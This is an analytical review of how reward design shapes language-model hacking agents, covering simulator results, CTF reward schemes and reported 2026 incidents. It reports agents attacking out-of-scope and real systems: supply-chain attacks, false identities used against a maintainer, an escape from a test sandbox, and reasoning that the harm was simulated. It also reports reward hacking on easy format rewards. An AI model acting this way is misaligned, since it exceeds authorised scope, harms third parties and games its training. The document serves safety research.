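In five small grid worlds, an AUP agent with a perfect model of its surroundings avoided every side effect tested. A variant that penalised only losses failed one test because it disabled its own off-switch. The model-free version, which has to learn from experience, failed the same test and never reached the goal when λ exceeded 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which removed all the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, and the penalty for that loss was larger than the goal's reward of 1.

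Later work applied AUP to SafeLife, a set of randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the benchmark and reported that its baseline agents performed their tasks well but caused large side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained agents with a single auxiliary goal learned from random exploration. They measured damage to green cells, which did not affect the task reward, much as surplus hosts do not affect a target-only reward except through the actions used on them.

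| Task | Side effects compared with plain PPO | Reward compared with plain PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The penalty reduced damage in every task, but by very different amounts. Raising λ made the agent more cautious, and raising it further stopped the agent from moving at all. Turner and colleagues note that the agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

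According to Overman and Bayati (2026) in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, AUP has no principled way to choose λ and doesn't guarantee how often the agent does harm. Their method raises the weight after each harmful action and lowers it after safe ones, much like the Lagrangian update, and keeps the long-run rate of harm below a chosen target. This again limits only the average, so a single test could still include a serious violation.

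## What language-model attack agents are rewarded for

A simulator agent starts with no knowledge of networks, so its behaviour comes entirely from the reward, the learning algorithm and the simulator. An agent built on a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, has already learned from pretraining what an exploit is and which tools testers use. Its developers have usually trained it further by reinforcement learning on general tasks such as mathematics and programming. When an attack begins, it also receives a written instruction, or prompt, which *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) describes as specifying the task, the tools and any operational constraints.

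A prompt can therefore tell the agent to reach T and leave A2 alone. Its effect depends on how training has taught the model to respond to such instructions. The agent can still attack A2, which a mask would prevent, and the prompt doesn't set how valuable T must be to outweigh the prohibition, as a penalty would.

### Training on tasks with a checkable answer

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the agent must find a hidden string of text, the flag, which a program can check automatically. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, researchers began training attack agents on such checks in 2025, counting a captured flag or root access as success.

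Many of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here R_i is the total reward of attempt i. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive score more likely and those in attempts with a negative score less likely.

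Suppose a language model attacks the running example four times, with a reward of 1 for root on T and no other reward. Two attempts take three hosts, one takes all five, and one fails after taking D. The three successful attempts each earn 1 against an average of 0.75, so GRPO reinforces the five-host attack as much as the three-host ones. If every attempt succeeds, each one's score relative to the average is 0, and the model learns nothing more from the task even if it still makes detours. In NASim, action costs would still favour the shorter attacks.

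Subtracting 0.1 for each host would eventually change this. The four rewards would be 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and −0.1, with an average of 0.45, so the five-host attack would still score slightly above average. GRPO would start to discourage that attack only once failures became rare.

None of the following three studies makes such a deduction. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters, first on walkthroughs written by human experts and then on live CTF tasks. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) trained a model of the same size to break weak encryption. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) trained a smaller model to gain root access from an ordinary user account on a single Linux machine.

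| Study | Reward for success | Other terms | Result | Charge for hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, live stage | 1.0 for the flag | +0.1 for a working command, −0.1 for a failed one, −0.2 for ending on a wrong flag | from 1 to 8 of 33 tasks after both stages | none |
| Muzsai and colleagues | 1.0 for the flag | 0.5 for code that runs, 0.2 for a valid tool call, 0.1 for the format of the answer | from 35% to 88% of challenges | none, and no network |
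| Normann and colleagues | 1 for root, −1 without it | up to 1 more for a fast success | from 40.8% to 93.3% of runs | none, and only one host |

The results aren't comparable because Kong and colleagues count a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeds, Muzsai and colleagues allow eight attempts, and Normann and colleagues score every run. Much of the gain Normann and colleagues report came before reinforcement learning, when training on a stronger model's successful attacks raised the success rate to 79.2 per cent.

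### When extra commands earn rewards

*Pentest-R1* rewards working commands, which has the opposite effect of an action cost. An agent that captures the flag with its first command earns 1.0, while one that captures it on the eighth and last turn, after seven working commands, earns 1.7.

In the running example, this reward would give the agent about 0.18 for taking A2 on the way to T, after allowing for failed attempts. As in the earlier step-limit example, the limit of eight turns would still deter the detour, but a limit of 12 would not.

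This calculation concerns a network that Kong and colleagues did not use. Their results also show no sign that the model padded its attacks. On Cybench, a set of 40 CTF tasks, the trained model produced about 31 per cent less text than the untrained one, although this total depends on both the length of the model's reasoning and the number of its commands.

The first stage of training instead gives up to 1.0 for producing the same command as the human expert, and less for a command that only resembles it. An attack on a host absent from the walkthrough would therefore earn little. This is the closest any of the three designs comes to a penalty for attacking unneeded hosts, but it would equally reward any detour the expert made. Agents trained with either stage alone solved only three of the 33 tasks.

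Under the reward scheme used by Muzsai and colleagues, an agent can earn 0.8 without finding a flag. They observed that on hard challenges, where correct flags were rare, their models learned to collect the easier rewards for formatting and syntax and stopped pursuing the solution. The researchers then trained only on easy challenges and penalised invented program output and flags guessed without any work. Becker and colleagues' deep Q-network agents failed in a similar way, scanning without ever breaking in, though they did so because scanning carried the smallest penalty rather than the best reward.

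### When speed earns a bonus

Normann and colleagues tested two bonuses for efficiency, both of which the agent receives only if it gains root:

R_round = 1 − H/h_max

R_cost = 1 − C/C_ref

H is the number of rounds the agent took, h_max is the maximum allowed, C is the total running time of the model and its tools, and C_ref is a reference time. Neither bonus can fall below 0. Since failed attempts get no bonus, the agent can't improve its reward by giving up early, as it sometimes can when each action is penalized.

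The two bonuses would create different incentives to spread across a network. An agent can issue several commands at the same time in one round. Suppose an agent in the running example is allowed 20 rounds. Taking A2 as a separate detour lowers its reward by about 0.11, but attacking A1, A2 and A3 simultaneously raises its reward by about 0.01, because it is less likely to lose a round to a failed exploit. The round bonus therefore gives it a slight incentive to attack all three hosts at once.

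The bonus based on running time includes the time of every command, so each simultaneous attack reduces it. Normann and colleagues had warned that, for this reason, the number of rounds is an imperfect proxy for effort, and they used the time-based bonus in their final model. It still doesn't count hosts, so it would favour a fast route through three workstations over a slow one through a single server.

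### Other security training

*Mastermind* (2026) gives partial credit for milestones when a model tries to reproduce a known flaw in a software project. It trains the planner but not the model that carries out the plan. *Antares* (2026) trains models to locate flaws in code, with rewards for finding the right location, submitting an answer and using tools correctly. It also reports that the developers of Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, another security model, had to penalise badly formatted output to stop reward hacking, in which a model collects reward without doing the intended task. These tasks concern source code, so a penalty tied to hosts would not apply.

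Some developers train attack agents without an explicit reward. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) uses 486 records of solved challenges as examples to imitate. Keeping only the solved attempts has much the same effect as a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two records end with the same flag, this selection treats them alike, even if one attack caused more damage.

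### General agent training

General training can also shape how a model attacks a network, even if none of its tasks involve hacking. In *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, a program inspects the state of the computer after each attempt. Every task must satisfy

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

where E₀ is the starting state and E* is a reference state in which the task is complete. These conditions say nothing about a state in which the agent has completed the task and also deleted an unrelated file. The program will give full reward for it unless its author thought to check for such damage.

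Other general rewards cover more than success. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used automatic checks for logic, code and instruction following. When comparing written answers, it gave no reward to those with fabricated citations or overconfident claims. Unlike a NASim agent, a model trained this way has been rewarded for respecting written requirements.

Outsiders often can't tell what a model was rewarded for. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), developers of research agents typically release the model and its training data, but not a specification of the reward that others could run and check. If developers of attack agents do the same, observers who see an agent take over extra hosts may not be able to tell whether the reward encouraged it.

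### Language models in network simulators

*No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared trained agents with language models on the same simulated networks. Each attacker had a planner, which chose a tactic and a part of the network, and an executor, which chose individual actions. In the trained attackers, both parts learned with PPO. In the others, both were language models with no training in the simulator.

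The attackers faced trained defenders in the fourth CAGE challenge and in Cyberwheel, a simulator used here with networks of 100 and 1,010 hosts. Each attacker ran 200 times per network, and an attack counted as successful if it disrupted at least one host. Each cell below gives the share of attacks that gained root, followed by the share that succeeded. The first row uses the best of three trained versions on each network.

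| Attacker | CAGE | Cyberwheel, 100 hosts | Cyberwheel, 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 81.5%, 78.5% | 89.0%, 81.0% | 3.5%, 0% |
| gpt-oss | 100%, 2.0% | 55.0%, 33.5% | 44.5%, 19.5% |
| Foundation-Sec | 96.0%, 18.0% | 85.0%, 50.5% | 91.0%, 55.0% |
| DeepHat | 20.0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

In a rare direct comparison of spread, DeepHat, a model specialised for security, compromised an average of 7.81 hosts per attack in CAGE, more than any other attacker, though it never disrupted anything. This ranking depends heavily on the threshold for compromise. DeepHat gained root on an average of only 0.21 hosts, the fewest of any attacker, so it would have spread the least by Becker and colleagues' definition, which requires root.

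The trained agents' reward may not explain why they took fewer hosts than DeepHat in CAGE. They earned the opposite of the defender's reward, so a break-in earned them nothing until they disrupted a host or interfered with a user's work. But gpt-oss and Foundation-Sec also took fewer hosts than DeepHat, and neither received any reward in the simulator. DeepHat does not always spread widely, since it took exactly one host per attack in Cyberwheel. Its wide spread in CAGE may just reflect the 500-step attacks there, in which it kept finding new hosts and seldom got further with them.

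The reward in Cyberwheel was closer to a per-host reward. The executor earned 10 for moving to a new host, 20 for gaining root on it and 50 for disrupting it, so it could keep earning rewards after its first success. For the network of 100 hosts, Shaikh and colleagues report the share of attacks that reached each stage, so it is unclear from those figures whether the trained agents continued after their first success.

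On the network of 1,010 hosts, no agent could move out of the first subnet. The trained agents discovered 21 to 50 hosts per attack but almost never gained root, even on the host they already held. Discovery earned a reward of 5, so they may have learned to collect an easy reward instead of a harder one. But with the same rewards, agents gained root in most attacks on the smaller network, so the rewards can't be the whole explanation. Shaikh and colleagues tuned the rewards but did not systematically test how changing them affects the agents.

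They also scrambled the planner's instructions to a trained executor in CAGE, and the executor took each action exactly as many times as before. It had learned to earn its reward without using the instructions. They report no equivalent test on the language models.

In an earlier comparison, the red-team task of *Depending on yourself when you should* (2024), a language model spread more widely than a trained PPO agent. The PPO agent did better early on but later kept repeating one action. The language model worked through the network breadth-first, accumulated more hosts and overtook the PPO agent after about 53 steps on average. The task gave more reward for more hosts, so the wider spread raised its score. A module for reviewing its own actions also helped the language model avoid repetition.

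Other comparisons measure only success. In *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (2026), language models wrote attack programs, and the better one had a compromise rate of 94.5 per cent across six networks. An agent trained by Double Q-learning succeeded on two of the six. The programs followed fixed rules, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a language model acts when it chooses each action itself. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) reports that Hackphyr, a model of 7 billion parameters fine-tuned as an attacker, matched the much larger GPT-4 on complex network intrusions, but gives no host counts.

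### Does the reward argument transfer?

The argument for applying the simulator findings to language models has four premises:

1. In a simulator, a reward for success alone gives an agent no reason to avoid surplus hosts.
2. The rewards used to train language models to hack are of this kind.
3. A language model learns to do what its training rewards.
4. What it learns carries over to real networks and new instructions.

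The premise about simulators is true only if no per-action penalty, discounting or tight step limit discourages extra actions. The agent is then indifferent to surplus hosts, so the argument supports expecting carelessness about them, not a preference for them. Any preference would have to come from elsewhere, such as pretraining on guides that recommend exploring a network thoroughly.

The published rewards largely fit the second premise, since none penalizes an agent for compromising hosts, although a bonus for speed would discourage some detours. But the training tasks rarely include other hosts for an agent to spread to. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* notes that CTF tasks typically have one target, identified in advance, and no active defender. Training on them therefore can't directly reward an agent for compromising hosts it doesn't need, or teach it to leave them alone.

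There is good evidence that language models learn what their training rewards. Muzsai and colleagues' models drifted towards the easy rewards, and the developers of Foundation-Sec had to prevent something similar. This effect is limited because GRPO compares only attacks that the model attempts. If pretraining has made the model unlikely to touch a payroll server, it may never attempt an attack that does during training, so GRPO would have no such attack to reinforce.

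The last premise is the weakest, because a NASim agent learns a numerical value for each host, whereas a language model has to judge a host from its name, its files and the prompt. It might treat a machine called "payroll" as a valuable target or as something to avoid. A language model also writes its own commands, so it can attack machines that the designer never considered. But the same freedom could reduce spread, because the agent might find a network diagram that identifies the target and not need to search for it.

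The prompt could matter more than either difference. A model rewarded for following instructions in general training may treat "do not touch A2" as a limit, even if its hacking reward ignores A2. Later CTF training could weaken this tendency, since an attempt that captures the flag gets the same reward whether or not it breaks a rule. The executor that ignored its planner shows what can happen when a reward doesn't depend on instructions, but it was a small network with no understanding of language. Evidence of how well language models keep to such limits has to come from tests and incidents outside these simulators.

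The simulator findings transfer to different degrees:

| Finding in simulators | For language-model agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for success alone treats needed and surplus hosts alike | survives | it follows from the reward, whatever kind of agent receives it |
| An agent that can't identify the target has to search for it | survives | documents and host names may shorten the search |
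| An incentive to save time can favour a route through more hosts | survives as arithmetic, but untested | a bonus for speed doesn't count hosts |
| An extra host is worth taking when its value exceeds the cost of the break-in | fails as a numerical rule | a real network has no table of values and costs |
| Each host gives its reward only once, which limits the gain from spreading | fails for some rewards | *Pentest-R1* rewards every working command |
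| Masking makes a forbidden attack impossible | fails for a fixed list of actions | the agent writes its own commands, so a firewall or filter has to block them |
| Potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy | the theorem survives, but its effect on spread is untested | these studies did not measure it on networks with surplus hosts |
| A higher reward per host leads to wider spread | untested | these studies did not vary the reward per host and count the hosts |

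Researchers could test the last of these with existing methods by training copies of one language model on generated networks like the running example. Some copies would get a reward for T alone, and others would also lose 0.1 per host. The researchers would then count the hosts each copy takes on new networks. Stating a scope in half of the test prompts would also show whether a written limit restrains a model whose reward did not include one.

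## What language-model agents did beyond their targets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had a model attack simulated networks with and without an explicit statement of scope. The statement cut the number of out-of-scope attacks by more than 80% but didn't end them. Most other evidence of out-of-scope attacks comes from accidents in which agents attacked real organisations while trying to solve an exercise.

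There are four possible explanations for such attacks, and more than one can apply to the same case:

- Reward for success: training rewarded the model for reaching its goal and took nothing off for the hosts it attacked on the way.
- Misconfigured environment: the testers left systems within reach that they thought they had closed off, or set a task that seemed to have no permitted solution.
- Unclear instruction: the prompt didn't say that those systems were forbidden.
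- Search for information: the agent broke in to find something out.

### A scope stated in the prompt

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested an OpenAI model, before its release, on 100 simulated hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a flag inside a network, and the prompt listed the address ranges in scope. The public internet was out of scope, though the model appeared to have access to it. In most exercises, the model was given a summary of earlier work, which said that everything tried so far had failed. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such attacks. Other language models simulated the result of every command, so the attacks could do no real harm.

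Souly and colleagues counted how often a model attempted a supply-chain attack, here meaning an attempt to get malicious code into an outside open-source project that the target might use. The prompt didn't suggest this. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver the code in 29.2 per cent of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did. Some attacks stalled before that stage, so the rates could have been higher with longer runs. But Souly and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so the rates don't show how common it is in ordinary testing.

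The outside project was an out-of-scope stepping stone, useful to the agent only as a way to reach the target. This resembles the earlier example in which the only route to T runs through the forbidden host A2. An agent rewarded only for success would be expected to take that route.

Souly and colleagues then added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the prompt for the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Because the comparison changed only the wording, this is strong evidence that unclear instructions contributed, though it doesn't explain the four remaining attacks.

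In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. An automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs Astra treated this as approval. Lindner and colleagues had proposed that an agent should ask for feedback when its task conflicts with a limit. Astra often did this, but no person was there to answer. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

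OpenAI's own tests ranked the models the other way round, with Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In one test, according to figures quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for Astra that models' awareness of being tested limits what such results can show. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can respect a boundary in one kind of task and cross it in another.

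### Eight models on the same scenarios

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, extended the comparison to eight models, including several of Anthropic's. They also examined the models' written reasoning to see why the models sometimes did not attack. The rates they report for Astra and Sol differ slightly from the earlier ones.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
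|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly cited the scope or the harm, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited difficulties that a more capable model might overcome.

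All eight models faced the same scenarios, so the environment and the prompt can't explain a range from 0 to 60 per cent. Differences in training or capability must account for much of it, but the comparison doesn't show which part of training was responsible. The models also interpreted the test differently. Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and may have attacked more readily for that reason. Newer Anthropic models more often suspected that they were being tested for alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), and may have held back as a result.

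### AISI's 122 runs of July 2026

AISI built these scenarios after a real incident. In July 2026, it ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. OpenAI (2026) describes the task as compromising three connected environments to retrieve a final flag. The prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. AISI had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, but it didn't tell them what else they could or couldn't do there. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

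AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Sol's two actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The ten runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from a long series by one Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and public messages that later agents found and used. Sol also reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. One agent's decision may therefore have raised the count in several runs.

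In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A count of compromised hosts would therefore largely miss this incident. ScopeBench would probably label all ten runs as violations because its label includes failed attempts.

AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence at a hard task, open internet access and a lack of instructions about using it. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task seem unsolvable within its scope, but agents went out of scope in some correctly configured runs too. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found the attacks unsurprising, given the open internet and disabled classifiers. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but they applied to all 122 runs, and AISI found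 no unsanctioned action in 112 of them.

Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary the model was working from, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 statements. Yet when they asked it directly with that information in place, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

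A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples. The model responded much more to an explicit prohibition than to facts that implied one. The lack of a prohibition explains only part of its behaviour, because it still attacked in those 3 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model they compared, and all of these arguments supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They call their evidence about training relatively indirect because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

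### Real companies treated as part of an exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Their task was to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

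| Model | What it attacked | Extent | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | a company with the same name as the fictional target | one organisation, in four runs | continued |
| Mythos 5 | systems that installed a malicious package it had published | 15 systems, then more infrastructure belonging to one security company | concluded that it was in a simulation |
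| Internal research model | a company's web application | about 9,000 targets scanned, one organisation compromised | stopped |

All of these systems were out of scope, but the agents attacked them for different reasons. Opus 4.7 mistook its victim for the target. The research model was looking for alternatives to a target it could not reach, so its victim is closest to a searched host. It compromised one organisation, but its scanned-only count was close to 9,000.

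Mythos 5 compromised 15 systems by publishing a single package, without choosing the victims individually. In NASim, compromising 15 hosts takes at least 15 actions. An action cost would have applied only once to publishing the package, and a mask on the 15 addresses would not have prevented it.

Anthropic later found a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. All four cases were in tests built by one supplier, Irregular. OpenAI describes a similar incident with its own models in Irregular's tests, where a fictional target again shared its name with a real website. Models from two developers made the same mistake in Irregular's tests, which is good evidence that the misconfiguration contributed.

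In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after a closer study, it withdrew part of that explanation and concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to complete the task. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 attack with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, so unclear instructions probably mattered more in its case.

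Anthropic also looked for the cause in its training, which outsiders could not do, but found no definitive root cause. Some transcripts from reinforcement learning contained the same biased reasoning, but it did not become more common as training progressed. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the training tasks didn't directly reward that reasoning.

This evidence doesn't rule out a reward for success as a cause. A reward that neither encourages nor penalizes biased reasoning would leave its frequency roughly unchanged, just as a reward for T alone can leave detours through A2 in place. The check also measured biased reasoning, not willingness to attack forbidden hosts. Anthropic found that adding alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, so the choice of training tasks does affect it.

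Anthropic also recreated the incidents in simulation. When the only solution was outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. In AISI's scenarios, those two newer models attempted to deliver malicious code in at most 1 per cent of runs. The tests measured different actions, but the gap is large enough that neither rate should be treated as a fixed property of a model.

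### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic points out that its own models didn't need to escape, because they already had internet access. Such access therefore doesn't explain the OpenAI case, though it does explain the incidents in Irregular's tests. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk investigated the agents' behaviour for Redwood Research and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Järviniemi and colleagues cite their August report among the evidence that models attack real targets.

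In principle, an agent might break into an outside system to learn something about the test, such as how its scorer works. This search would differ from that of a NASim agent, which looks for the target.

A reward for success could make it valuable to know how the scorer works. Suppose an agent would pass half its tests without that knowledge and 90 per cent with it. If passing earns 1 and nothing else affects the reward, the knowledge raises the expected reward per test by 0.4. A break-in that provides it would therefore increase the expected reward, unless the break-in lowered the chance of passing in some other way. The reward and search explanations could thus both apply to one break-in, though this example doesn't show that either explains the attack on Hugging Face.

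Help Net Security also reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google.

### Two tests of open-ended attacks

The agents in the December 2025 study *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* had an explicit list of permitted addresses on a university network, which makes the study a potentially useful contrast. But its comparison of agents with professionals is based on the vulnerabilities each found, so it doesn't show whether the agents kept to the list. That would require a log of every connection.

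In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the external hosts, which reduced the number of hosts they needed. The reported results cover success, time and cost, so it is unclear whether the agents compromised any hosts they did not need.

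### How the explanations fare

Neither AISI nor Anthropic traced an attack to a specific training reward. The table shows how far each case supports the four explanations.

| Case | Reward for success | Misconfigured environment | Unclear instruction | Search for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated tests of Astra | plausible, but not tested | internet access and earlier failures were part of the design | strong support | not tested separately |
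| AISI's 122 runs | indirect support | partial support: some prompts were wrong | partial support: no rule on internet use | little support |
| Anthropic's incidents | no definitive cause found in training | strong support | stronger for Opus 4.7 than for Mythos 5 | some support from the research model |
| Hugging Face | plausible, but not established | agents broke through the isolation | not established | not established |

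The evidence is strongest for unclear instructions as a cause, because AISI changed the wording and kept the scenarios the same. Misconfiguration explains how agents reached some of the real systems, but not why models behaved so differently once they had access. Reward could explain some of that difference, but nobody has published an experiment that changes only the reward.

These cases also provide little evidence about whether agents compromise more hosts than they need, because investigators looked mainly for out-of-scope attacks. They would not have counted an agent that compromised ten permitted hosts when three were enough.

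### A controlled test

Researchers could test all four explanations by extending the experiment proposed earlier, in which copies of one model train on different rewards. They would also vary each condition of the attack separately, on simulated networks isolated from real systems.

| What varies | Explanation tested | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward: the flag alone, or the flag minus a penalty for each out-of-scope host | reward for success | copies rewarded for the flag alone go out of scope more often |
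| Whether a permitted route to the target exists | misconfigured environment | out-of-scope attacks are more common when it doesn't |
| Whether the prompt forbids everything it does not list | unclear instruction | the prohibition reduces the attacks |
| Whether the prompt identifies the target | search for information | agents break into fewer hosts when it does |

The four factors, with two settings each, give 16 combinations. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. At the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power), a researcher needs about 17 runs per setting to tell a violation rate of 50 per cent from one of 10 per cent, but about 550 per setting to tell 8 per cent from 4 per cent. The researcher could spread those 1,100 runs across all 16 combinations, at about 69 each, but would need more to test how the factors affect one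 another. The researcher would also need several trained copies for each reward, because two copies trained in the same way can behave differently.

AISI's July runs show why each attack must start from a clean environment, with no accounts or messages left by earlier agents. The researcher could also vary the reply to an agent's requests for permission, since a clear refusal to Astra might have stopped attacks that an automatic reply did not. To tell searched hosts from surplus ones, the researcher would again need a record of what the agent knew before each break-in.
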